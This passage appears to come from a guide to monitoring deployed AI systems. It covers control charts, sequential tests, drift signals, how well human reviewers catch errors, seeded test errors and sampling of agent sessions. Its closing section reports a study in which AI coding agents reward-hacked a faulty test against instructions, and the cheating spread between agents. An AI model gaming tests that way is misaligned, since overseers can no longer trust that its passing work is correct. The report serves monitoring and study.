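The CUSUM chart nearly halves the delay in detecting a rise to 3% without increasing the number of false alarms. It has no advantage for large jumps, so a monitor can reasonably run both charts on the same reviews. According to SAS's *XCHART Statement*, CUSUM charts are more efficient for shifts of 0.5 to 2 standard deviations, a range that includes the agency's rise from 2% to 3% (about 1.4 standard deviations). For a shift of one standard deviation in a continuous measurement, SigmaXL reports that a CUSUM chart takes an average of 9.93 samples to signal, compared with 43.89 for a control chart for individual values.

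Here too, faster detection means more false alarms. If the monitor lowered the CUSUM limit from 10 to 7, it would detect a rise to 3% after about four weeks, but would have a false alarm roughly every two years instead of every seven. The monitor should choose the limit by weighing the burden of an unnecessary investigation against the harm from 190 extra wrong decisions a week.

*Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) simulates changes in the patient population and uses CUSUM charts to track the share of cancers that a model detects. It reports few false alarms and short delays in detecting the changes. A real hospital would also have to wait to learn which patients had cancer.

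### Why repeated tests give false alarms

Instead of using a chart, a monitor might add each week's reviews to the running total and test whether the overall error rate exceeds 2%. If the monitor tests at the 5% level every week for a year and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm is about one in three instead of 5%, because the observed rate fluctuates by chance and each test is another opportunity for it to be high enough to appear significant.

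Dividing the 5% by 52 would prevent this, but *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) points out that this correction is too conservative. The correction ignores the overlap between consecutive tests, even though most of the data in the week 30 test was also in the week 29 test.

Sequential tests allow the monitor to look as often as necessary. One simple version starts with a score of 1 and updates it after each review:

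- For an error, multiply the score by 3% ÷ 2% = 1.5.
- For a correct decision, multiply it by 97% ÷ 98%, or about 0.99.

These factors compare how likely each result is at an error rate of 3% and at 2%. If the true rate is 2%, the score's expected value stays at 1, as in a fair bet. A gambler who starts with one euro, makes only fair bets and never goes into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 euros. So if the monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches 20, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, even if the monitor checks after every review for years.

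This guarantee makes detection slower when the system starts well and deteriorates later. While the true rate is 2%, the score usually shrinks each week. After 40 such weeks, it would be so small that, if the rate rose to 3%, the score would take about another 38 weeks to reach 20. A CUSUM chart avoids this delay by keeping a running sum that never falls below zero, but it will give a false alarm if it runs long enough.

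Averaging over the whole period causes a similar delay. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a test based on a model's average error since monitoring began, designed to control false alarms while keeping the delay short. But if the agency's error rate was 2% for 40 weeks and then rose to 3%, the running average would take another 40 weeks to reach 2.5%. A monitor should check what period a test covers before relying on its guarantee.

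### Signals that don't need reviewers

Finding the correct answer for 400 decisions a week is expensive, and in medicine the answer may not be known for months. Monitors therefore also watch signals the software already records, such as the share of paper forms, the refusal rate, how often caseworkers override the system and how many cases it processes.

These signals cover every decision, so they can reveal very small changes. The agency makes about 19,200 decisions a week and refuses 20%. Chance alone would move the weekly refusal rate by less than 0.9 percentage points in nearly all weeks. If the arrears fault suddenly appeared and caused 10,000 wrongful refusals a year, it would raise the rate by one point, and an alarm set at 0.9 points would have about a two-thirds chance of going off in the first week. Refusals also vary with the season and the economy, so the monitor should base the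 alarm limits on past weeks as well as on the formula for chance variation.

The refusal rate can also rise because more ineligible people apply. It can stay level while a fault adds equal numbers of wrongful refusals and wrongful grants. Similarly, inputs can change without affecting accuracy. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (2024) found that a model's performance is a poor guide to whether its inputs have changed, and that detecting such changes depends heavily on sample size.

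In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (2025), Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues used records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to simulate the deployment of a model that predicts deaths in hospital. They tested for changes in the model's inputs without using patients' outcomes. They found no shift when they compared the whole pandemic period with earlier data, because averaging over such a long period hid a shift in April 2020, during the first wave and lockdown. They detected that shift when they looked at 14 days at a time.

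The researchers detected no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive version of a heart test. They did detect shifts at another hospital after changes in how often doctors ordered two other blood tests, and the model became worse at identifying which patients with respiratory disease were most at risk. A monitor who watched only for new equipment would have investigated the new heart test and missed the changes in ordering.

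*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider set of signals on past chest X-rays at two NHS trusts. The service monitored image quality, the findings reported by two commercial AI tools and how often human readers accepted those findings. At one trust, it compared each tool's findings with those expected from the patients' age and sex, using CUSUM charts that each had about a 5% chance of a false alarm. One tool triggered alarms for three types of finding and the other for one. The researchers acknowledge that some of these alarms may be due to chance, because they ran many charts without adjusting for the number. Without reference labels, the alarms also can't show whether either tool became less accurate.

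At the other trust, readers' estimated acceptance rate rose from about 70% to 83% over ten sessions. Luis and colleagues note that the rise could reflect well-founded confidence or automation bias. No individual reader crossed the control limits, so the trend is weak evidence about any one reader.

That trust also lost its data on images and AI findings because the platform kept the raw data for only 30 days and the researchers extracted it too late.

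If a system makes decisions without people, there are no overrides to count. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* therefore suggests having radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays that the AI classed as normal. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) describes a more automated method that raises an alarm when estimated errors increase, but not when the inputs change in harmless ways. Like any risk score, though, the estimate may miss a new kind of error.

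### How long real changes went unnoticed

The Mayo Clinic uses 17 of its own radiology algorithms, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. In *State of the AI*, Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) describe how staff monitor them with daily alerts, weekly control charts and annual reviews. Weekly counts showed that two algorithms had stopped running. In one case, technologists had renamed a type of scan, so the software no longer sent it to the algorithm. In the other, a change in the technical architecture had stopped images from reaching the algorithm. Before the clinic expanded its monitoring in 2024, radiologists often discovered such failures themselves when results were missing.

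A gradual change took much longer to explain. An algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck failed on more and more scans through much of 2024, while the running average of its failure rate stayed below 5%. Staff reported individual failures, but each looked unique. Only the annual review linked the failures to new CT scanners, and more precisely to the large images and thin slices these scanners often produced. Without the algorithm's outline, specialists needed a median of 44 minutes per case instead of 19.

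The AI company Anthropic has published the dates of several faults in its Claude models and products, in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

| Change | Began | Fixed or reversed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 | 30 |
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 34 |
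| A bug repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 15 |
| A prompt instruction to write less | 16 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 4 |

These periods include the time needed for diagnosis and repair. The last one was probably short partly because engineers were already investigating complaints.

The server fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to one model. Even if every affected request had produced an error, the error rate would have risen by less than the increase from 2% to 3% that the agency's control chart takes ten weeks to detect. On 29 August, a routine change in how servers shared the load sent more requests to the wrong place, and the affected share peaked at 16% two days later. Complaints jumped the day of the change, but staff didn't immediately connect the two.

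Anthropic says its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. It promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers. In the 2026 cases, evaluations and internal use again failed to reproduce the problems at first. Some employees were not using the public version, and one bug affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Both times, user reports helped to identify the faults, although the reports initially looked like normal variation in feedback.

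### What to do after an alarm

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports experts' views, collected for the US standards agency NIST through workshops and a literature review. Participants saw no settled answer on how often to monitor, how to set baselines or what deviation should trigger action. One was also unsure what organisations plan to do once they detect an anomaly. The agency should decide how to respond to anomalies before the first alarm, while nobody has a reason to explain it away.

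The monitor first checks for simple problems, such as duplicate cases, a new reviewer or a changed definition of an error. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes using CUSUM charts to track how often clinicians disagree with an AI judge. It recommends reviewing the system, the judge, the grading criteria and the mix of cases after an alarm, since any of them could have changed.

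Drawing another sample to confirm the alarm can take too long. To distinguish an error rate of 3% from 2% reliably, the agency would need about 2,000 new reviews, or five weeks of its normal work. Meanwhile, the monitor can read the recent errors and compare them with a dated log of updates, prompt edits, new forms and rule changes. The last week in which the sum on a CUSUM chart was zero gives a rough estimate of when the rise began.

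The monitor then has to decide whether the system can keep running during the investigation. The choice depends on how serious the errors are and what would replace the system:

- If the errors are minor or the alarm is doubtful, the agency can continue and review more cases.
- If they affect one identifiable group, it can send that group's cases to caseworkers.
- If they followed an update, it can restore the previous version, provided it kept a copy and the old version still fits the current rules.
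- If they could cause serious harm and no narrower measure would prevent it, it should suspend the system.

*High Time for Pathology AI* recommends setting separate warning and stop thresholds, and suspending the system when safety is at risk. Switching a system off can also cause harm. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* gives the example of a judge that blocks unsafe outputs or directs urgent cases to staff, and advises checking before release that the fallback works. If the agency suspended its system, its fifty caseworkers would have to decide cases from scratch instead of only approving them, so families might wait months for support.

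Developers should not retrain a model until the monitor knows what caused the change. The Mayo Clinic first stopped sending the algorithm the images it was likely to fail on, while developers worked on a new model. Retraining the benefits system on recent decisions would be useless if reviewers had merely become stricter, and harmful if those decisions contained the new error. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, calls for repeating all the original pre-deployment tests after any change to the model.

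Finally, the monitor decides whether to keep the old baseline. If the law has changed what counts as an error, the monitor needs to set a new baseline. But if the agency recalculates the baseline every quarter from the latest results, a system that gets slightly worse each quarter may never trigger an alarm. The monitor should therefore keep the original baseline on the chart and record who approved any new baseline and why.

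## How well people catch machine errors

Samples, slices and control charts all rely on people who can recognise a wrong decision. In the earlier example, the agency's reviewers caught 80% of wrong decisions and marked 3% of correct ones as wrong. Both rates can change with how rare errors are, how long the reviewer has been working and whether the reviewer has already seen the system's answer. An agency has to measure both rates to know whether its human checks work.

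### Recognising an error and being willing to act

Two caseworkers can be equally good at telling wrong decisions from correct ones and still catch very different shares of the errors, because one needs less evidence before stepping in. Signal detection theory has separate measures for how well a person can tell the two kinds of decision apart (discrimination, d′) and how much evidence the person needs before marking a decision as wrong (the criterion, c). Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to people who look for inaccurate and unfair outputs.

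A monitor can calculate both from the catch rate (the reviewer's sensitivity) and the false-positive rate:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-positive rate)

c = −½ × (z(catch rate) + z(false-positive rate))

Here z(x) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share x of the area to its left. For 80% and 3%, the values are 0.84 and −1.88, so d′ is 2.72 and c is 0.52. Someone who guesses has a d′ of zero, and a positive c means the person leans towards letting decisions through.

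The table compares three caseworkers with the same d′ of 2.72. Each handles 20,000 decisions a year, of which the system gets 600 wrong.

| Caseworker | Catch rate | False-positive rate | Errors corrected | Correct decisions overturned | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 90% | 7.5% | 540 | 1,450 | 1,510 |
| Moderate | 80% | 3.0% | 480 | 580 | 700 |
| Reluctant | 60% | 0.7% | 360 | 130 | 370 |

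If the caseworkers had approved every decision, 600 would have been wrong. Only the reluctant caseworker does better than that. Correct decisions outnumber wrong ones 32 to 1, so overturning even a small share of the correct ones adds many errors. If a colleague rechecked every marked decision from the full file and never made a mistake, the eager caseworker would prevent the most errors, but would create about 1,000 hours of rechecking a year.

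Telling staff to be more vigilant may only make reluctant caseworkers eager to flag outputs as errors, without making them better at telling errors from correct outputs. To find out whether training has improved that ability, the monitor has to measure false positives as well as errors caught.

### Long watches and rare errors

During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why British radar operators missed signals late in their shifts. He had people watch a pointer move around a blank clock face for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of these after the first half-hour.

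This result is hard to apply to caseworkers. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in such experiments are brief, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the expert moves on. A benefits file also stays on the screen until the caseworker moves on. Mackworth's experiment is a reason to worry about long sessions, but it doesn't show how many hours a caseworker can work before missing more errors.

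The evidence on rare errors is stronger. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people search for tools among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. They also took much less time to decide that a picture contained no tool when tools were rare.

Mitroff and Biggs found a larger difference in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, which used data from millions of searches in an airport security game. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. One type of error can therefore be rare enough to escape notice even when errors overall are fairly common.

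Some of these misses happen when people give a response they didn't intend. Fleck and Mitroff showed in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) that people respond faster when searching for rare targets, and that many misses disappear if they can correct their last response. An undo button is a simple precaution, though it can't help a caseworker who never noticed the error. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026), Dewis, Hout and colleagues compared searches for rare and common targets among 60 people and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention.

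Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, explain that rarity mainly changes the criterion, so people demand more evidence before they report a target, while d′ stays much the same. This is sensible if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, since the reluctant caseworker in the table left the fewest wrong decisions, but not if a miss leaves a family without rent money and a false alarm takes half an hour to recheck.

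These experiments used pictures, and the effect may not carry over to tasks such as reading a benefits file. If it does, it will bias the results of the test sets that monitors use to correct for missed errors. Reviewers who know that half the cases in a test set are wrong will probably flag more cases, both right and wrong, than they do in ordinary work. The test will then overstate their catch rate and false-positive rate, and the corrected error rate will be too low. The monitor should instead mix test cases into the normal queue.

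### Deferring to the machine

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes two forms of automation bias. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system gave no warning. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. A caseworker who skips a file because its risk score is low may make an omission error, and one who accepts a refusal caused by the arrears fault makes a commission error.

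Green cites an experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues that compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. People without it monitored the instruments better, because those who had it missed events that it didn't report. Green also cites a study of live facial recognition in London, in which police judged the system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

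People can also trust algorithms too little. Green reports that American judges often override algorithms that recommend releasing defendants before trial, which leads to more detention. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that showing AI predictions to professional radiologists didn't improve their performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew. They did perform better when they had information about the patient that the AI lacked.

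A monitor therefore needs to know how often each group of caseworkers accepts a wrong proposal and how often it overturns a correct one.

### The experiment with Greek teachers

People may defer to any suggested answer, whether it comes from a machine or a colleague. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece, following a plan they had registered in advance.

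Each teacher saw one student exercise with a suggested score of 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the five answers were correct, so the right score was easy to work out. For some teachers, four answers were correct, so the work deserved an 8 and the 5 was too harsh. For the others, only one was correct, so the work deserved a 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The researchers also chose at random whether to tell each teacher that the score came from a colleague or from an AI.

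The teachers then gave their own score. The outcome was how far that score was from the correct one, so a teacher who left the 5 unchanged was off by 3.

| Suggested score | Average distance, "colleague" | Average distance, "AI" | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.384 | 1.584 | +0.300 (0.104 to 0.496) |
| Too lenient | 1.930 | 1.813 | −0.108 (−0.627 to 0.412) |

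Teachers corrected the harsh score less when they thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for characteristics such as age, experience and county, the difference was 0.300, or 22% of the average distance under the "colleague" label. The unadjusted averages differ by 14%. The label made no statistically significant difference for the lenient score, although the confidence interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for the harsh score. In a combined analysis, however, the label's effect did depend on the direction of the error.

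The label explains only a small part of the teachers' error. Those who thought a colleague had given the harsh score still ended up about 1.4 points from the correct one, even though they had the list. No group graded the exercise without a suggested score, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the suggestion from that of teachers' own ideas about a fair grade.

The effect of the AI label on harsh scores was clear among teachers under 51, those with a postgraduate degree and those who rated their own technological skills highly. It was small and not statistically significant among older teachers and those less confident in their skills. Goulas and colleagues warn that the confidence intervals for some of these groups overlap. Still, an agency has no reason to assume that people comfortable with technology will be better at catching its errors.

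Each teacher made a single decision, for a charitable donation of €0.50, and knew which answers were right. A caseworker has to work out the right decision from the file, under time pressure, thousands of times a year. The researchers expect that such conditions could either increase deference or prompt more independent judgment. The direction of the effect is worrying for the benefits agency because a wrongful refusal is a harsh error.

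### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, some require that an official be able to override the algorithm, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that all of these policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, which people mostly cannot do.

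Agencies can easily satisfy a restriction on solely automated decisions by adding an official who approves everything. Letting officials override the system doesn't help if they override its correct decisions. Policies that require meaningful human involvement usually expect officials to understand the system and consider all the evidence independently. But Green cites experiments in which explanations didn't improve people's use of algorithmic predictions and sometimes increased their trust in wrong ones. He also cites research showing that automation bias persists after training and explicit instructions to check.

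One reason is that agencies often buy a system because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to judge its predictions, which can be harder than making the predictions themselves.

Green's other objection is that an ineffective check can be worse than none, because it makes a flawed system look safe and shifts blame to the person at the end of the process. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a risk score in sentencing as long as they exercised discretion, and upheld a sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that a score is useless if it never changes a decision.

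He wants agencies to justify each algorithm in writing before they adopt it, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and to get approval through a public review. He would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, because better oversight would only make them look more legitimate.

Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions that nobody can check against the case file, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Benefit decisions are often easier to check, because a caseworker with enough time can recalculate the amount from the payslips and the rules. His evidence is therefore weaker for them, although the Greek teachers left errors in place even when the right answer was easy to find.

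### Replies to Green

One reply is that oversight fails because organisations set it up badly. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) argue that an effective overseer needs enough power to change what the system does, access to the relevant information, self-control and the right intentions. Fifty caseworkers with five minutes per case and a target to meet probably lack at least one of these. Agencies could try to fix these conditions, but the argument doesn't show that caseworkers would then catch most errors.

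By the EDPS's definition, effective oversight must have a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, so somebody has to test whether it does. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check whether an organisation meets such a standard. An auditor could use a checklist, with items such as whether overseers have learned about automation bias and whether the system has a stop button. Or researchers could have overseers monitor the system for a set time and measure how many bad outputs they detect and whether they override the right ones.

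A checklist costs little, but an agency could meet every item on it while its caseworkers miss half the errors. Testing how well caseworkers catch errors requires people trained in experimental methods, and the results may not apply to another office or after a system update. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by testing when the checklist gives no clear answer. They also warn that, without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant.

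Another response is to have people audit a sample of an AI system's actions afterwards instead of approving each one. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) proposes this for software security, where AI systems would carry out reversible actions within set limits. He hypothesizes that at high volumes this would catch more errors than having a person approve each action, but no experiment has yet tested this directly.

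Green's criticism doesn't apply directly to such audits, because he uses "human oversight" to mean judgment at the moment of a particular decision. Sample reviewers will also miss errors, but the agency can give them half an hour per case, hide the system's answer and correct statistically for what they miss, which it couldn't afford to do for every decision. An audit still comes too late for families the agency has already wrongly refused, so the agency also needs to know how well its caseworkers' checks work.

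### Measuring the catch rate with seeded errors

A seeded error is a known mistake that the monitor places in a reviewer's normal queue. Airports in many countries use the technique. Software projects a fictitious gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag, then immediately notifies the screener that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must take remedial training, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026).

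The benefits agency could build its seeds like this:

1. List the types of error that earlier samples found, and decide how many seeds of each type to make. Matching their real frequencies gives the best estimate of the overall catch rate.
2. Take closed files that experts have judged correct, and replace identifying details consistently throughout.
3. Change the system's proposal to the one that the fault would have produced. Altering the applicant's documents instead can leave contradictions that give the seed away.
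4. Have two experts confirm, without seeing the planned answer, that the new proposal is wrong and that the file contains enough information to show it.
5. Prepare correct cases in the same way. Without them, a caseworker who marked every test case as wrong would get a perfect score.
6. Release the cases at random times, and make the software hold back the letter whatever the caseworker decides.
7. Record how many seeds each caseworker catches and how many of the correct test cases they mark as wrong.

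If the true catch rate is about 80%, the usual sample-size formula gives 62 seeds to measure it to within ten percentage points and 246 to measure it to within five. Five seeds per caseworker each month would make 250 across the team, enough to measure the team's catch rate to within five points every month. Measuring a single caseworker's catch rate to within ten points would take a year.

Monthly scores for individuals would be mostly noise. Someone who catches 80% of errors in the long run will catch two or fewer of five errors in about 6% of months. In a team of fifty such caseworkers, about three would look incompetent by chance in any given month.

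Giving each caseworker more seeds makes errors more common than they are in normal work. A caseworker handles about 1,670 decisions a month, and the system gets about 50 of them wrong. Adding 62 seeds would more than double that number, so the monitor would be measuring how well people catch errors when errors are more than twice as common as usual. The monitor could save work by giving the same seed to ten caseworkers, but the results would then depend heavily on a few files, and colleagues may warn each other about them.

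Experienced reviewers may learn to recognise planted errors (seeds). The dates might be slightly wrong, the applicant might have no earlier correspondence, or every test case might come from the same office. The monitor can check for this by showing reviewers 20 seeds and 20 real errors and asking which are which. A reviewer guessing on all 40 would get 27 or more right about 2% of the time, so a score that high suggests that the seeds have a visible flaw. Retiring old seeds regularly also helps.

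The monitor should also compare seeded errors with errors the system made itself. Experts can decide a random sample of cases again and count the real errors that caseworkers missed. Ghanem divides the share of the system's own errors that a reviewer misses by the share of independently seeded errors that the reviewer misses. If caseworkers miss 40% of real errors but only 20% of seeded ones, the ratio is 2. The seeded errors may be too easy to spot, or the caseworkers may be prone to the same mistakes as the system. Either way, the results on seeded errors overstate how well the caseworkers protect applicants.

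### Which remedies have evidence

Seeding can improve detection as well as measure it. In one of Becker and colleagues' experiments, 32 students searched for two rare letters among similar ones. Adding trials that always contained a target, and giving feedback after them, raised the students' catch rate on the ordinary trials from 68.0% to 75.6% without significantly increasing false alarms. But the added trials made up a quarter of the total, whereas five seeds a month would be 0.3% of a caseworker's queue, so the agency shouldn't expect a similar gain.

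The benefit is also limited to the kind of error that is seeded. When Becker and colleagues seeded only one of the two letters in another experiment, people got no better at finding the other. Seeds based on the arrears fault would probably not help caseworkers notice that the system had confused turnover with profit. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not lead screeners to catch more cancers than having two people screen each image, although a second screener doubles the work.

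Green cites experiments in which making a preliminary decision improved how people used an algorithm's suggestion, and Ghanem cites one of them as evidence that this reduces over-reliance. Asking people to judge before they see the AI's answer is therefore a sound rule for sample reviews. In everyday approval, it would remove much of the time the system saves, so the agency might reserve it for refusals or high-risk cases.

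Feedback can make reviewers better or worse at catching errors. If errors are rare and a reviewer learns the right answer after every case, most of the feedback confirms that nothing was wrong. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on road hazards and blood cells in which such feedback made people more reluctant to report rare targets. Without feedback, by contrast, people sorting items sometimes broaden a category as its members become rarer. A reviewer might start to mark trivial flaws as errors when the system improves. Feedback works better on a set of cases with many errors than on an ordinary day's cases. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's team tried seven remedies for missed rare targets, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped. These bursts also increased false alarms.

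Several plausible remedies have failed in the laboratory. People still missed rare targets more often when they were forced to wait before answering or shown which parts of the image they hadn't looked at. Asking them which item most resembled a target did eliminate the effect, but it meant they picked a suspect in every image. When researchers then asked whether that suspect was a real target, people missed the rare ones again. The studies Green cites suggest that explaining the system's reasoning and reminding people to be careful have had little success either.

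Shorter checking sessions could plausibly help caseworkers catch more errors, but this is unproven for this kind of work. The agency could test the idea by randomly choosing 25 of its caseworkers to check decisions for only two hours at a time, with other duties in between, while the other 25 work as before. After three months, each group would have seen 375 seeds. If shorter sessions raised the catch rate from 80% to 88%, the agency would have roughly an 85% chance of detecting the difference. The chance would be somewhat lower if caseworkers differ widely in ability. The agency should also compare false positives, because caseworkers on shorter sessions might catch more errors simply by flagging more decisions.

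## Monitoring AI agents

An AI agent works through a task in many steps, whereas a benefit decision is a single output that a reviewer can compare with a reference label. The agent chooses each step based on what happened before and uses tools such as a web browser, a database or an email program. Suppose the agency gives an agent the 40,000 applications a year that never reach a decision. The agent reads the file, searches tax and population registers for the missing facts, writes to the applicant or an employer, enters the figures and submits the application. Most applications take one session of about 20 actions, so the agent carries out roughly 800,000 actions a year. The software stores a transcript of every session.

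### Actions, sessions, tasks and groups

The monitor has to choose what to draw and judge, and each choice answers a different question.

| Sampling unit | Question | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Action | How often is a single step wrong? | The agent enters a business's turnover as its profit |
| Session (one continuous run) | How often does something go wrong during a run? | The agent opens a stranger's tax record before finding the right one |
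| Task (one application, sometimes over several sessions) | How often is the result wrong? | The application goes forward without a second payslip |
| Group of agents | How often does one agent's mistake reach others? | One agent saves a wrong rule in shared notes and others apply it |

As with decisions and households, the error rate by session depends on how the errors are grouped. If 2% of actions are errors and sessions average 20 actions, 40% of sessions contain an error when no session has more than one, but only 5% do when errors come in batches of eight. Neither the action rate nor the session rate gives the share of applications that end up wrong, because an agent may correct its own mistake, or one early mistake may spoil everything after it.

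A monitor who checks only results will miss improper conduct, such as the breach of privacy when an agent opens a stranger's tax record and then completes the application correctly. Sampling only actions will miss omissions. If the agent should have asked for a second payslip and didn't, the log has no entry for the request, so the error can't be sampled. The session is probably the best default sampling unit for the agency, since a reviewer who reads all of it can see the wrong actions, the missing ones and usually the result. Irreversible actions, such as payments and messages to outsiders, should have their own stratum.

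### Why 2,000 actions can be worth 300

Suppose the monitor draws 100 sessions at random, and reviewers judge all 20 actions in each. That makes 2,000 judged actions, but actions in the same session are alike because they share a file, a set of instructions and anything the agent misread at the start.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike actions in the same session are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than actions from different sessions, and 1 if each session is either entirely right or entirely wrong. If 5% of all actions are wrong and ρ is 0.3, another action from the same session as a wrong one has a 33.5% chance of being wrong (0.05 + 0.3 × 0.95).

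If σ² is the variance of a single action's result, the number of errors in m independent actions has a variance of mσ². Correlation adds ρσ² for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of actions, so the variance becomes mσ² × (1 + (m − 1)ρ). The factor by which it grows is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7

The 2,000 actions therefore give only as much information as 2,000 ÷ 6.7, or about 300, independent ones. At an error rate of 5%, the margin of error is 2.5 percentage points, not the 1.0 that the ordinary formula gives.

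This is consistent with the HHS Office of Inspector General's argument that several claims from one patient don't harm an estimate, because the auditors in that example drew individual claims, whereas the monitor here drew whole sessions. If the monitor drew 2,000 individual actions from the list of 800,000, they would come from about 1,950 different sessions and the ordinary formula would hold. But reviewers would have to understand about 1,950 sessions to judge little more than one action in each.

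Judging a few randomly chosen actions per session often takes the least work. Suppose a reviewer needs 15 minutes to understand a session and two more minutes to judge each action. The table shows how much work it then takes to get an estimate as precise as one from 300 independent actions.

| Actions judged per session | Design effect | Sessions | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 300 | 85 |
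| 4 | 1.9 | 143 | 55 |
| 20 | 6.7 | 101 | 93 |

The cheapest number is √((15 ÷ 2) × (1 − ρ) ÷ ρ), which is about four here. A higher correlation would lower it.

The monitor needs a guess at ρ to plan the sample, but not to analyse it. If the sessions are equally long, the monitor can calculate the error rate in each of the 100 sessions and treat those rates as 100 observations. In the example, their standard deviation would be about 12.6 points, and dividing that by √100 gives a standard error of 1.26 points and the same margin of 2.5. If sessions differ in length, the monitor should divide the total number of errors by the total number of actions, because a plain average of the session rates would give a session of five actions as much weight as one of 200. The monitor then calculates the standard error with a formula for ratios.

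This mistake is easiest to make when the sample contains no errors. If reviewers find none in the 2,000 actions, applying the rule of three to actions gives an upper limit of 0.15%. But the monitor drew only 100 sessions, which supports an upper limit of 3% on the share of sessions that contain an error. Reviewers also can't tell from such a sample how strongly errors cluster.

### Errors that spread from agent to agent

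Correlation can extend beyond one session when agents read each other's work. Vaid (2026) studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using 17 preregistered experiments on 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it broke these rules to pass the faulty test.

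In one experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, all running the same OpenAI model. Over five rounds, each agent saw the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. Every network contained one planted agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Where the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share was only 12% by then. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

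A neighbour's example doesn't explain the whole gap between 44% and 2%, because Vaid did not assign cheating neighbours at random after the planted one. Some agents also cheated after seeing honest teammates fail the test. Experiments that changed only what agents saw give better evidence of cause. Adding one accepted cheat to a shared record raised cheating from 44% to 96% in one model and from 17% to 58% in another. By contrast, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. On a second problem in the networks, no agents cheated. How far an error spreads depends heavily on the model and the task, so the 44% from the networks is not a reliable estimate for an agent that fills in benefit applications.

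When agents' errors are correlated, a sample gives less information than its size suggests. Suppose the agency's agents share notes in groups of 200, and the correlation between errors within a group is only 0.1. The design effect is then 1 + 199 × 0.1, or 20.9. If the monitor picks ten groups and reviews one session from every agent in them, the 2,000 sessions give about as much information as 96 independent ones. Someone who assumed independence would report an error rate of 5% with a margin of about one point, when the real margin is about 4.4 points.

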